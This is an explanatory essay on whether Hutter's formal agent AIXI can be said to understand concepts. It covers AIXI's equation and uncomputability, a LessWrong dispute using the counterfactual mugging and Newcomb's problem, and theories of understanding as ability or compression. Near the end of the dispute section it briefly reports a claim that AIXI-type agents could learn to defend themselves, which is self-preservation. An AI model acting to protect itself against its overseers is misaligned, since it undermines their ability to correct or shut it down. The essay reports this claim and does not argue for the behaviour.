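# Can a Formal Agent Such as AIXI Be Said to Understand a Concept?

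## What is AIXI, and what does its definition say?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to answer the theoretical question of how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it initially knows nothing about. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, a rule taken from decision theory. It predicts data using Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly.

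People who study AIXI often talk about it as if it had a mind, saying that it cannot understand a copy of itself, its own death, or a world that no program could simulate. Others object that a formula can neither understand nor fail to understand. Who is right depends on what the formula contains, which is less than most descriptions suggest.

### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement, and the environment then returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$. Rewards can be rare, as in the chess example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.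 An observation and its reward make up a percept, and the history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. In the simplest version, the interaction lasts for a fixed number of cycles $m$, the agent's lifetime.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine writes on a tape that the other reads, and each has a work tape that the other cannot reach. The agent and environment affect each other only through the two shared tapes, an assumption called the Cartesian boundary.

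A policy is a function from histories to actions, like a table that lists every possible history with one action beside each. Two programs have the same policy if their tables agree in every row, even if they calculate differently and one is slower. AIXI is a policy in this sense, and Hutter's equation specifies the action in each row.

### The equation

In the one-line form that Hutter gave in 2012, the action in cycle $k$ is

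$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program, and $q$ stands for a program. Each $q$ takes in a sequence of actions and prints a sequence of percepts, so each is a complete hypothesis about AIXI's environment. The last sum includes only the programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ in response to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. The percepts before cycle $k$ are those the agent has already received, and the rest are one possible future, so a program that gets any past percept wrong is left out of the sum.

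Each program that passes has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, and an 11-bit program has half that. The last sum adds up these weights to measure how much support the imagined future has. The square bracket contains the total reward the agent would collect in that future.

Maxima and sums alternate to the left of the bracket. The sums average over percepts, which the environment determines, and the maxima pick out the best actions, which the agent chooses. The two operations must follow the order of events because the best action in a later cycle can depend on earlier percepts. This procedure is called expectimax search. It resembles a chess program's lookahead, except that it averages over possible replies instead of assuming the opponent's best one. The "arg" in front means that the output is the first action of the best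 plan, not the plan's value.

To see how the parts work in a simplified case, suppose the machine had only three programs, the agent could only go left or right, and the agent's lifetime was two cycles.

| Program | Length | Weight | Pays 1 in cycle 1 for | Pays 1 in cycle 2 for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | left | left |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | right | right |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | right | left |

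If the agent goes left first, it earns 1 under A and 1 more by going left again, which contributes 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Under B and C, the first left earns 0, which rules out A. The better second action is then right, which earns 1 under B and contributes 1/8. Going left first is therefore worth 5/8. If the agent goes right first, it earns 0 under A and then 1 by going left, which contributes 1/4. Under B and C, it earns 1 immediately, and the better second action is right again, which earns 1 more under B only. Together, B and C contribute 2 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/16 = 5/16. Going right first is therefore worth 9/16, so the agent goes left.

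Now suppose the reward is 0. This rules out program A and leaves B and C with odds of two to one, so the agent goes right. If C is the true environment, the agent has earned no reward in its lifetime, even though it chose the better action by its weights both times. AIXI's actual definition works the same way, but with infinitely many programs.

### The universal prior and the mixture

The starting weights are the universal prior, which Solomonoff defined by imagining a universal machine fed random bits, each chosen by a fair coin flip. The chance that the flips produce a particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$. The chance that the machine's output begins with a given string is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output begins with that string. A string with a short program therefore gets a higher probability than an irregular one. Hutter credits the underlying attitude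 to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest. The exact weights depend on the choice of universal machine.

AIXI learns by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with the history. The weights in the equation never change. Dividing each remaining program's weight by the sum of the remaining weights gives the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. The equation omits this division because it would scale every action's value by the same factor, leaving the highest-valued action unchanged.

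Newer papers usually write the same idea with probability distributions in place of programs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) starts from a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments $\nu$, each with a prior weight $w(\nu)$ above zero, and defines the mixture $\xi$ as their weighted sum:

$$\xi(e_1 \ldots e_t \parallel a_1 \ldots a_t) = w(\nu_1)\,\nu_1(e_1 \ldots e_t \parallel a_1 \ldots a_t) + w(\nu_2)\,\nu_2(e_1 \ldots e_t \parallel a_1 \ldots a_t) + \cdots$$

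Here $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ are the members of the hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, and the factor after each weight is the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$. AIXI is the policy that does best on average when the mixture supplies the percepts. In this form, if a hypothesis assigned the actual percept a low probability, its share of the total shrinks by Bayes' rule, and the share falls to zero only if the hypothesis assigned the percept probability zero. The two forms are compatible because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted collection of deterministic ones.

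For AIXI proper, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the class $\mathcal{M}$ to contain every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. This includes every environment a computer can simulate, whether deterministic or random.

The universal prior is well regarded because of a theorem Solomonoff proved about pure prediction. If the data come from a computable probability distribution that the predictor does not know, the mixture's predictions converge quickly to the true probabilities. For a sequence of bits, the expected squared error, summed over all time, is less than about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution, up to an additive constant.

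The corresponding result for an agent that acts is weaker. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, point out that AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. In general, it does not learn what would have happened if it had taken other actions. An agent that always turns left at a junction may never correct a false forecast about the road to the right.

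### What is missing from the formula

The equation has symbols for actions, observations, rewards, programs and program lengths, but none for objects, causes, concepts, beliefs or the agent itself. It still determines the next action for every history once someone has fixed the universal machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, the lifetime and a rule for breaking ties between equally good actions. Nothing further about AIXI's opinions or grasp of the situation could change those actions.

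Descriptions of AIXI in ordinary language are much richer than its formal definition. *The AIXI Architecture*, a 2018 supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the agent as a scientist who begins by "admitting" that it could be in any environment and then narrows the possibilities down. In 2012 Hutter wrote that the short programs guide AIXI's behaviour and so "constitute knowledge for AIXI". In the same article, he says that any ontology, or division of the world into kinds of things, is implicit in the programs. He also says that logical deduction is not part of the architecture, though AIXI might come to reason logically if that helped it collect reward. He leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware even in the thin technical sense of having and using a model of itself.

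Even calling the mixture a "belief", as textbooks routinely do, is optional. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss hypotheses that stop producing predictions after a while. No algorithm can exclude all such hypotheses in advance. One can take such a hypothesis literally, as a description of a world that may end, or treat the stopping as a defect in a forecasting device. On the second view, the mixture is a practical way of pooling many forecasts, and nobody has to suppose that any of them is true. The mixture is the same function on either view, so its formula does not settle which is right. Wyeth and Hutter show that the choice starts to matter when one replaces AIXI's reward sum with other goals, since one must then decide what a history that breaks off is worth.

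### Why no computer can run AIXI

Evaluating the last sum in the equation requires knowing which programs reproduce the history. The obvious method is to run all programs side by side and add each program's weight to the total once it has printed the right percepts. The total can only rise, so it gives better and better lower bounds. But a program that has printed nothing so far may print the right percepts in the next second or never, and there is no general way to determine which, so one could never know that the calculation was finished.

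That argument rules out one method of computing AIXI's policy, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no method works. Suppose some program computes the policy. Then someone could write an environment that runs this program and compares its output with the agent's actions. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the two match, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first mismatch. Since this environment is computable, it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some fixed starting weight $w$ above zero.

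In this environment, AIXI receives a reward of 0 in every cycle, because by definition it never deviates from its own policy. By the theorem about learning the value of one's own policy, its forecast of its own future reward sinks towards 0. The environment fits the history perfectly, so its share of the total weight never falls below $w$, and in it a deviation would bring the maximum reward from then on. Deviating is therefore always worth at least $w$. The forecast for following the policy eventually drops below $w$, and the best action is then to deviate, which AIXI by definition never does. The assumption that some program computes AIXI thus leads to a contradiction, so no program computes it, and AIXI is not among its own hypotheses.

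AIXI is computable if its lifetime is fixed and it has finitely many actions and percepts. With a lifetime of, say, a thousand cycles, the table has finitely many rows, so some program prints it, as Leike and Hutter note. But no program can take an arbitrary lifetime as input and return the right table. The computability of a short-lived AIXI therefore has no practical use, because there is no method for finding out which of the many possible tables is correct.

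Some uncomputable functions are further from being computable than others. A function is limit-computable if some program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right value, even though nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Hutter's 2012 article describes AIXI as limit-computable, but by 2015 Leike and Hutter had found two obstacles. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. The estimates for both can then converge while the higher estimate keeps switching between them, so the guess about which action to take never settles. The second arises when the lifetime is infinite, because the older definition of value for that case counts only the rewards in futures that go on for ever. Determining whether a simulated world goes on for ever is even harder than determining whether it will print its next percept.

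Their abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable, but they prove this only for an infinite lifetime, under the older definition of value and for specially chosen universal machines. For the fixed lifetime in Hutter's one-line equation, they prove that AIXI is uncomputable and at most one level above the limit-computable functions, which leaves open whether it is limit-computable in that case.

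The remedy is to require only an ε-optimal policy, one whose expected reward is always within a small margin ε of the best possible. Leike and Hutter also changed the definition of value so that rewards count even if the world later ends. With both changes, there is a limit-computable policy for an infinite lifetime, and the margin may even shrink towards zero over time. A program can therefore approach near-AIXI behaviour if given unlimited time, but we can't be certain how near it has come.

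### AIXItl

Hutter had already proposed a computable version, AIXItl, which limits programs to length $l$ and to running time $t$ per cycle. The programs AIXItl searches through are candidate policies, whereas AIXI's programs are candidate environments. Each policy takes the history as input and outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward.

Under this arrangement, a bad program could get a poor action chosen by attaching a huge estimate to it. AIXItl therefore begins with a long set-up phase, in which it goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs it finds proven never to overestimate their true expected reward under the universal prior. In each cycle after that, it runs all the remaining programs of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps each, sets the estimate of any that has not finished to zero, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

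AIXItl runs up to $2^l$ programs per cycle, so its computing time per cycle grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. Even if programs are limited to only 100 bits, this means about 10³⁰ runs for every action, and the set-up phase typically takes far longer. Hutter proved that no program within the same limits, and with a proof of the permitted length that it never overestimates its own reward, ever gives a higher estimate than the one AIXItl acts on. The guarantee does not cover programs that act well but have no short proof of their merit. Hutter expects AIXItl to behave, "in some sense", more and more like AIXI as the limits rise.

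Rougher approximations run on ordinary computers. Hutter's 2012 article describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It considers only a sample of the possible futures that AIXI would consider, and its hypothesis class is far smaller.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence because, by definition, it gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure. This measure rates an agent by its average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues add that practical algorithms that scale have been hard to find, and that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

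AIXI itself is a function from histories to actions. One line of mathematics defines it, but no machine can compute it in general. This raises the question of whether such a function can either understand or fail to understand anything.

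## How did the dispute arise, and what did each side say?

The dispute began in a 2011 comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The thread was about selfishness, and AIXI came up only as an example. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, asked in *Where do selfish values come from?* why people care more about themselves than about others, given that nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain.

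### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Dai described three agent designs. In the first, the agent's values depend on its own perceptions, as AIXI's do. AIXI values only the rewards it receives itself, so it needs no description of itself to favour itself, and it places no value on a reward that goes to a copy. In the second, the agent has fixed values about the state of the world, which include a detailed description of the individual to favour. In the third, the agent starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

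Dai ruled out the fixed description for humans because we are not born with one. The other two designs are not reflectively consistent, meaning such an agent would, by its own standards, want to become a different kind of agent. A comment under the post gives the example of a selfish person who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If the person thinks they are equally likely to end up as either copy, a generous choice is worth 2 × 1/2 = 1 unit to them beforehand, and a selfish choice only 1/2. But the copy that chooses will be as selfish as the original, so it will take the one unit. The person would therefore do better to change their values before being copied.

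### The counterfactual mugging

Dai's own evidence of inconsistency was that both designs refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov proposed in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on the same forum. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails, and paying will change nothing in the real world except that you lose $100.

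Refusing saves you $100, but averaged over both results of the toss, people who would pay gain ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and people who would refuse gain nothing. You cannot sign a contract beforehand because you learn of the game too late.

Decision theories disagree about whether to pay. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, advises keeping the money. So does evidential decision theory, which counts whatever the choice is evidence for. Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed, advises paying because it evaluates the choice across both results of the toss. One commenter objected that you might just as easily meet "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. With these sums, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about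 a third.

### Would AIXI pay?

When a commenter asked why AIXI would refuse to pay, the reply described a simplified AIXI with only two hypotheses, an environment in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails, each with probability one half. Once this agent observes tails, it assigns probability one to the tails environment. Paying $100 there would gain it nothing, so it refuses.

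The same agent would plan to refuse even before the toss. After heads, Omega asks for nothing, so the agent takes no action that shows whether it would have paid. The heads program therefore prints some fixed reward $R$. Planning to pay after tails is worth $R/2 - 50$ and planning to refuse is worth $R/2$, so refusing is better by 50 dollars whatever $R$ is. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) states the general rule that in AIXI's framework, the environment's outputs can depend on the past and on the agent's decision, but not on its policy. Omega's gift after heads depends on the policy, because it depends on what the agent would have done after tails.

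This result does not depend on uncomputability, since anyone can work out the two-environment agent's choice by hand. Another commenter suggested that AIXI cannot commit itself to paying because it recalculates its action in every cycle. As someone pointed out in reply, this does not follow, because an agent whose decision rule favoured paying could recalculate in every cycle and still pay each time.

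The answer changes if Omega asks repeatedly. According to LessWrong, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that most people would pay if Omega regularly asked such questions. A program can then record how AIXI responded to earlier tails and pay out after heads accordingly, so paying now brings AIXI more reward later.

### Telling AIXI what the problem is

The two-environment version did not satisfy everyone, because it assumes that the agent's hypotheses are about heads and tails in Nesov's game. Thought experiments usually assume that the agent knows the rules. For most idealised agents, one can write the rules into the agent's beliefs, in the terms those beliefs use, but AIXI has only programs and sequences of percepts. Showing its camera a page that explains the game would rule out only the programs that fail to output that image. Programs that output the image and then break every rule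 on the page would remain.

Many programs therefore fit a history in which AIXI sees the explanation and then tails, and its action depends on their weights. Suppose there are just two programs. Paying loses $100 in both, but in the second, anyone who pays later receives $10,000. If the second program has a share $s$ of the weight, paying is worth $10{,}000s - 100$ dollars, so the agent pays if $s$ is above 1%. Seeing tails does not determine $s$. The commenter who raised this difficulty added that programs that model the game properly might even imply paying, since the choice of a particular tails program could carry information about other worlds.

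That last suggestion does not fit Nesov's version of the game. Nesov stipulated that paying changes nothing else in reality, and AIXI adds up only the rewards in futures that continue its actual history. Under any program consistent with the stipulation, paying costs $100 and returns nothing. If AIXI put all its weight on such programs, it would refuse to pay. Getting all the weight onto them is still difficult, and nobody in the thread described a history that would do it.

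### The claim about copies

Another commenter thought the answer depended on what AIXI values. If it maximised revenue across all its copies in the multiverse, it would pay, because the copies that saw heads would collect the $10,000. One objection was that the coin toss could be replaced by a mathematical fact, such as whether the quadrillionth digit of pi is even. That digit is the same in every universe, so no copy would collect, even though committing to pay before learning the digit would have been a good bet.

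The other objection started the dispute. A commenter wrote that AIXI is "incapable of understanding the concept of copies of itself". The commenter said it could not even find itself in the universe, because it is an uncomputable algorithm that models the whole universe as computable. When someone asked for a source, the commenter cited unpublished work that Daniel Dewey had presented at an internal meeting of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The commenter was probably Stuart Armstrong, a researcher there who later wrote about whether AIXI would protect itself, after joint research with Dewey. According to the commenter, computable versions such as AIXItl have a similar problem, because they would have to be exponentially larger than they are to model themselves well.

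The claim appeared again in the thread, now covering "counterfactual versions" of AIXI as well as copies. A critic replied that it clarified nothing. The critic said that one can treat AIXI as the formal definition of a strategy that behaves in a certain way, and that "whether this definition 'understands' something is a wrong question". Hutter used similar words in 2012, calling AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", but he said this because AIXI is not computable in the ordinary sense and was not discussing whether a definition can have a mind.

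The claimant answered that the question was not wrong, because the phrase was "a human-understandable statement of a more complex formal fact". This defence requires someone to produce the formal fact, though not to believe that AIXI has a mind. The claimant offered such a fact, based on another thought experiment about a predictor.

### Newcomb's problem with a copied AIXI

In Newcomb's problem, you see a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega has already predicted your choice and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, yet the people who take only the opaque box leave with a million.

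In the claimant's version, Omega makes its prediction by copying AIXI and running the copy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control". The same calculation always gives the same result, so if the agent takes one box, its copy did too. An agent that reasons this way takes only the opaque box. The claimant argued that AIXI has no correct hypothesis about what its copy will do, because all of its models are computable and the copy is not.

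The reply was that AIXI's programs need not be models of the copy. They generate percepts, and people can interpret them in many ways. The claimant had shown only that one interpretation fails, since no program can be the copy. A program can still contain an action that AIXI determines, because an uncomputable definition can pick out an ordinary program. For example, "the program that prints 1 if AIXI takes one box here, and 0 if it takes both" describes one of two trivial programs, even if no general method can determine which. A computable model of AIXI's whole policy must be wrong for some history, but it can be right about the single choice that Omega has to predict.

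What AIXI would do depends on how its programs treat the opaque box. Leaving aside stranger possibilities, there are three cases.

| Contents of the opaque box in the program | Reward for taking one box | Reward for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Full, whatever AIXI does | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty, whatever AIXI does | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only if AIXI takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

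Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one if the contents are independent of the action, and $999,000 less if they match it. AIXI therefore takes one box if the programs in which the contents match the action hold more than a thousandth of the total weight. AIXI's definition allows such programs. A percept may not depend on later actions, but AIXI sees what is in the opaque box only after it has chosen, so a program need not fix the contents until it has read the action.

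A thousandth is a small weight, so when one program with matching contents competes against one with independent contents, AIXI takes one box as long as the matching program is at most nine bits longer. The choice of universal machine can therefore change the result. The starting weights can also matter far beyond this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a badly chosen universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

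People can also disagree about whether a program with matching contents models Newcomb's problem. Omega is supposed to have filled the box before the choice, so one could object that the program describes a different game, in which the box fills at the last moment. One could also reply that the program predicts every percept correctly, which is all it needs to do. AIXI's formula gives no reason to prefer either view.

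The claimant admitted to having over-simplified and agreed that AIXI's behaviour in such cases depends on exactly how one specifies the problem and AIXI. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, a later LessWrong post, repeats the broader claim that AIXI cannot model itself as part of the universe or identify the computer running its code as "me". It adds that agents of this type could still learn to defend themselves in certain circumstances.

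### What the exchange left open

The concession was about AIXI's behaviour, and both sides could keep their positions whatever AIXI did with the boxes, so it did not settle whether the original question made sense. The critic had not explained why a definition cannot understand anything, and the claimant had not explained when a sentence about understanding is a fair way to state a formal fact.

Even if the phrase "cannot understand copies of itself" is shorthand, it is unclear which fact about AIXI it stands for. The claimant pointed to AIXI's uncomputability. A separate fact, the rule that an environment cannot respond to the agent's policy, explains the refusal to pay in the counterfactual mugging much better. The two-environment agent still refuses, even though it is easy to compute and a program could copy it exactly. Neither fact implies that AIXI would take both boxes in Newcomb's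 problem, although someone who heard the phrase might well expect it to.

The claimant read the programs as models of a universe that contains a copy of AIXI, while the critic read them as generators of percepts that people may interpret as they like. Until someone chooses an interpretation, we can say that a program output a percept that AIXI never received, but not that the program is wrong about the copy.

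## What does understanding a concept require, and could a definition have it?

People use the name "AIXI" for four different things. The critic in the LessWrong thread objected to asking what a definition understands, but only one of the four is a definition. The same ambiguity arises with perfect play in chess. One can define it in a sentence: always play the move that leads to the best result against the best replies, and take the first in alphabetical order if several are equally good. That sentence determines a strategy, which is a list of every possible position with one move beside each, though nobody knows the full list. A chess program is a procedure for choosing moves, and a computer running the program is a physical object that plays games.

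| Thing called "AIXI" | What it is | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Hutter's equation, with the universal machine and other details filled in | Yes, on paper |
| Policy | The function that gives one action for every history | Yes, as a mathematical object |
| Algorithm | A step-by-step procedure for finding the action | For a fixed lifetime, yes, but no general method can identify it. Otherwise there are only approximations, such as AIXItl |
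| Machine | A physical system that runs the algorithm | For approximations only, such as the computers that ran MC-AIXI-CTW |

The policy specifies which actions follow which histories, so it contains everything relevant to understanding unless understanding also depends on how the actions come about or on what kind of object produces them.

### Understanding as ability

To make understanding measurable, Thórisson and Kremelberg propose in *Do Machines Understand?* to test whether a system can predict a phenomenon, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it, and create or re-create it. *Evaluating Understanding*, by Bieger and Thórisson, illustrates such tests with an adder, a small electronic circuit that adds three binary digits. In a prediction test, the system might have to work out the sum from the inputs, or infer from an AND gate's output of 1 that both of the gate's inputs were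 1. In a goal test, it might have to switch on one output within ten time steps while keeping a particular internal signal off, although it controls only two of the three inputs. Because the circuit has delays, the system must also act at the right time.

AIXI would probably do well on the goal test, because its hypotheses include a program that simulates the circuit and gives a reward for success. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) cites a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. But success may depend on the choice of universal machine. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) quotes a later paper's conclusion that this dependence "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI".

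The other tests need more setup because AIXI outputs only actions. It would answer questions about the circuit, or explain it, only if its actions included writing and good answers brought reward. For Bieger and Thórisson, re-creating the circuit means proposing a complete model of it, not necessarily building it. AIXI's equation includes programs that simulate the circuit, but AIXI has no reason to print one unless a reward depends on it.

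The policy determines the score on every test, since it fixes the action after each history. But a policy is a function, and a function cannot receive questions or produce answers. Only a machine can do that, so only a machine can have the abilities, even though its policy determines what they are.

Passing is also only evidence of understanding. Bieger and Thórisson call understanding "an internal property of a system". They count understanding of a phenomenon as perfect when the system's models capture all the relations among the phenomenon's parts, and between those parts and the rest of the world. Thórisson and Kremelberg describe understanding as a process of creating and verifying models. They argue that doing a task doesn't prove that one understands it, because someone can follow instructions blindly. They add that a machine's success at a task doesn't prove that the task requires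 no understanding.

AIXI's equation does not create or verify models. It includes every program from the start, and the history only rules some of them out. An algorithm could create and verify models step by step, but AIXI's computable relatives differ in whether they do. MC-AIXI-CTW adjusts the weights of its hypotheses about the environment as data arrive. AIXItl searches through policies instead, and its definition does not require the policy it selects to contain a model. By this standard, a computer running MC-AIXI-CTW has a better claim to understand tic-tac-toe than one running AIXItl, even if both play equally well.

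Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, drop the requirement of internal models. They characterise a subject's understanding of an object by a set of pairs, each consisting of a list of inputs and the output the subject produces from it. A verifier, either a person or another system, decides which inputs are relevant. For apples, a human verifier might ask what one can cook with them and offer a cup of apple juice to taste. The definition sets no threshold for understanding, and verifiers can be wrong. For example, someone who cannot tell English from French may conclude that a language model understands English after watching it process French.

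This definition fits AIXI's policy closely, because a policy is already a set of pairs of histories and actions. To characterise AIXI's understanding of copies, a verifier would look at the actions paired with histories that involve copies. Two verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same pairs. For example, the simplified AIXI in the counterfactual mugging refuses to pay, which a supporter of updateless decision theory would mark as a failure and a supporter of causal decision theory as a success. For AIXI itself, no verifier has a general way to look up the pairs, so a verdict usually has to rest on theorems about them.

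Zhang and colleagues still assume a subject that produces the outputs. They count people, institutions and Turing machines as subjects, and suggest that even the universe could be treated as a huge machine that turns its current state into the next. A Turing machine is an idealised algorithm, so on this account an algorithm might understand something. The policy describes what the subject would do, as a completed exam paper records what a student did.

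### Understanding as compression

A pupil who knows that squaring means multiplying a number by itself can produce the squares of the numbers up to a thousand from that one rule. Most people would say this pupil understands squares better than one who has memorised all thousand as separate facts. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld develops this idea in *Understanding as Compression*, arguing that understanding something means having a compact representation of it from which one can generate the details as needed.

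Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal by the computer scientist Mahoney that applies a similar idea to machine intelligence. In the Turing test, a machine passes if judges who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Mahoney proposed replacing the conversation with a text to compress. This makes sense because compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives a character probability $p$, an ideal code needs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to store it. A character with probability 1/2 therefore takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three.

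When Legg and Hutter were writing, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, which would reduce a text of 100 million characters to about 19 megabytes. People, who can also use general knowledge and the logic of an argument, could reach about one bit per character, or 12.5 megabytes for the same text. The Hutter Prize originally challenged entrants to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, on the theory that compressing it very well requires a good model of the world as well as of English. One objection is that a young child knows a lot about how to interact with the world, but this knowledge would hardly help to compress an encyclopaedia.

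AIXI's equation includes every program that reproduces the agent's history, and gives shorter programs more weight. This weighting makes AIXI look like a perfect example of understanding by compression, but the equation also includes programs that store the whole history item by item and then continue with nonsense. Bennett describes AIXI as if it picked the simplest program that reproduces its history and used that to predict the future, but notes that this is a simplification.

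The mixture is still an excellent compressor. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces AIXI's percepts has $n$ bits. Its weight is $2^{-n}$, and the other programs that fit can only add to the total weight $W$, so

$$\log_2(1/W) \le n.$$

The left side is the number of bits an ideal code based on the mixture needs to encode those percepts. If exactly two programs fit, each 100 bits long, then $W$ is $2 \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-99}$, and the code needs 99 bits. The mixture therefore compresses at least as well as the best single program, but it uses infinitely many programs, and all but a few of them are very long.

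AIXI thus achieves short codes without a compact representation. Whether this counts as understanding depends on whether a compression account requires the short code or a rule that the subject can hold and use. The brevity of Hutter's equation doesn't show that AIXI has such a rule, since the equation is a compact description of AIXI's behaviour and not of anything AIXI encounters.

Compression is not a property of the policy either. In the earlier example with three programs, changing the weight of program A from 1/4 to 3/10 leaves every action the same but changes the probabilities, and therefore the code lengths. To find out whether an agent compresses its experience, we have to look at how it arrives at its actions.

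Bennett disputes the link between compression and intelligence, and proposes preferring the "weakest" model instead, which is roughly the one that describes how to complete the widest range of tasks. Suppose someone learning a sorting job sees three red apples go into the left-hand bin. "Red apples go left" and "red fruit goes left" both fit what they saw. The rule about fruit is weaker in this sense because it also covers red plums, regardless of its length. Bennett proves that maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for optimal performance, and that minimising description length is neither. Maximising weakness also did substantially better than minimising description length in the paper's experiments.

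These proofs assume no separation between the agent and its environment. AIXI's setting does separate them, so the proofs do not show that AIXI would do better with different weights. They still count against treating compression as a general definition of understanding. If a longer model can generalize to more new cases than a shorter one, someone with the longer model may understand more while compressing less.

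### A lookup table that behaves like a thinker

Compression has also been used to rule out lookup tables. According to Legg and Hutter, the researcher David Dowe argued that a machine taking the Turing test should also have to hold a compressed representation of its subject. This would exclude the lookup-table machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

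The machine works from a list of conversations. Programmers consider every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. To decide what is sensible, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in it. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It responds sensibly to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

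Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, where "intelligent" means having thought or reason. His argument excludes one kind of processing without requiring any other, so Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could still be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not theirs. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a person who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

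A lookup machine could share AIXI's policy in the same way. For a fixed lifetime, the policy is a finite table, and a device that stored the table would behave exactly as AIXI does. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of a thousand cycles, the table would have about 4 × 10⁶⁰¹ rows, so nobody could build the device. Block had already faced this objection to his own lookup machine, since an hour's conversation might require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a claim about the concept of intelligence fails if a counterexample is logically possible, even if nobody could build it.

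The comparison is imperfect because nobody thought up the entries in AIXI's table. But Block has another reason for the verdict that does not involve programmers. He argues that looking up an answer lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence needs. He has no theory of this richness, but suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. A machine that could somehow carry out the calculation in Hutter's equation, weighing every program and every plan, would apply such principles. If the same standard holds for understanding, that machine might understand something that the table device does not, even though they have the same policy.

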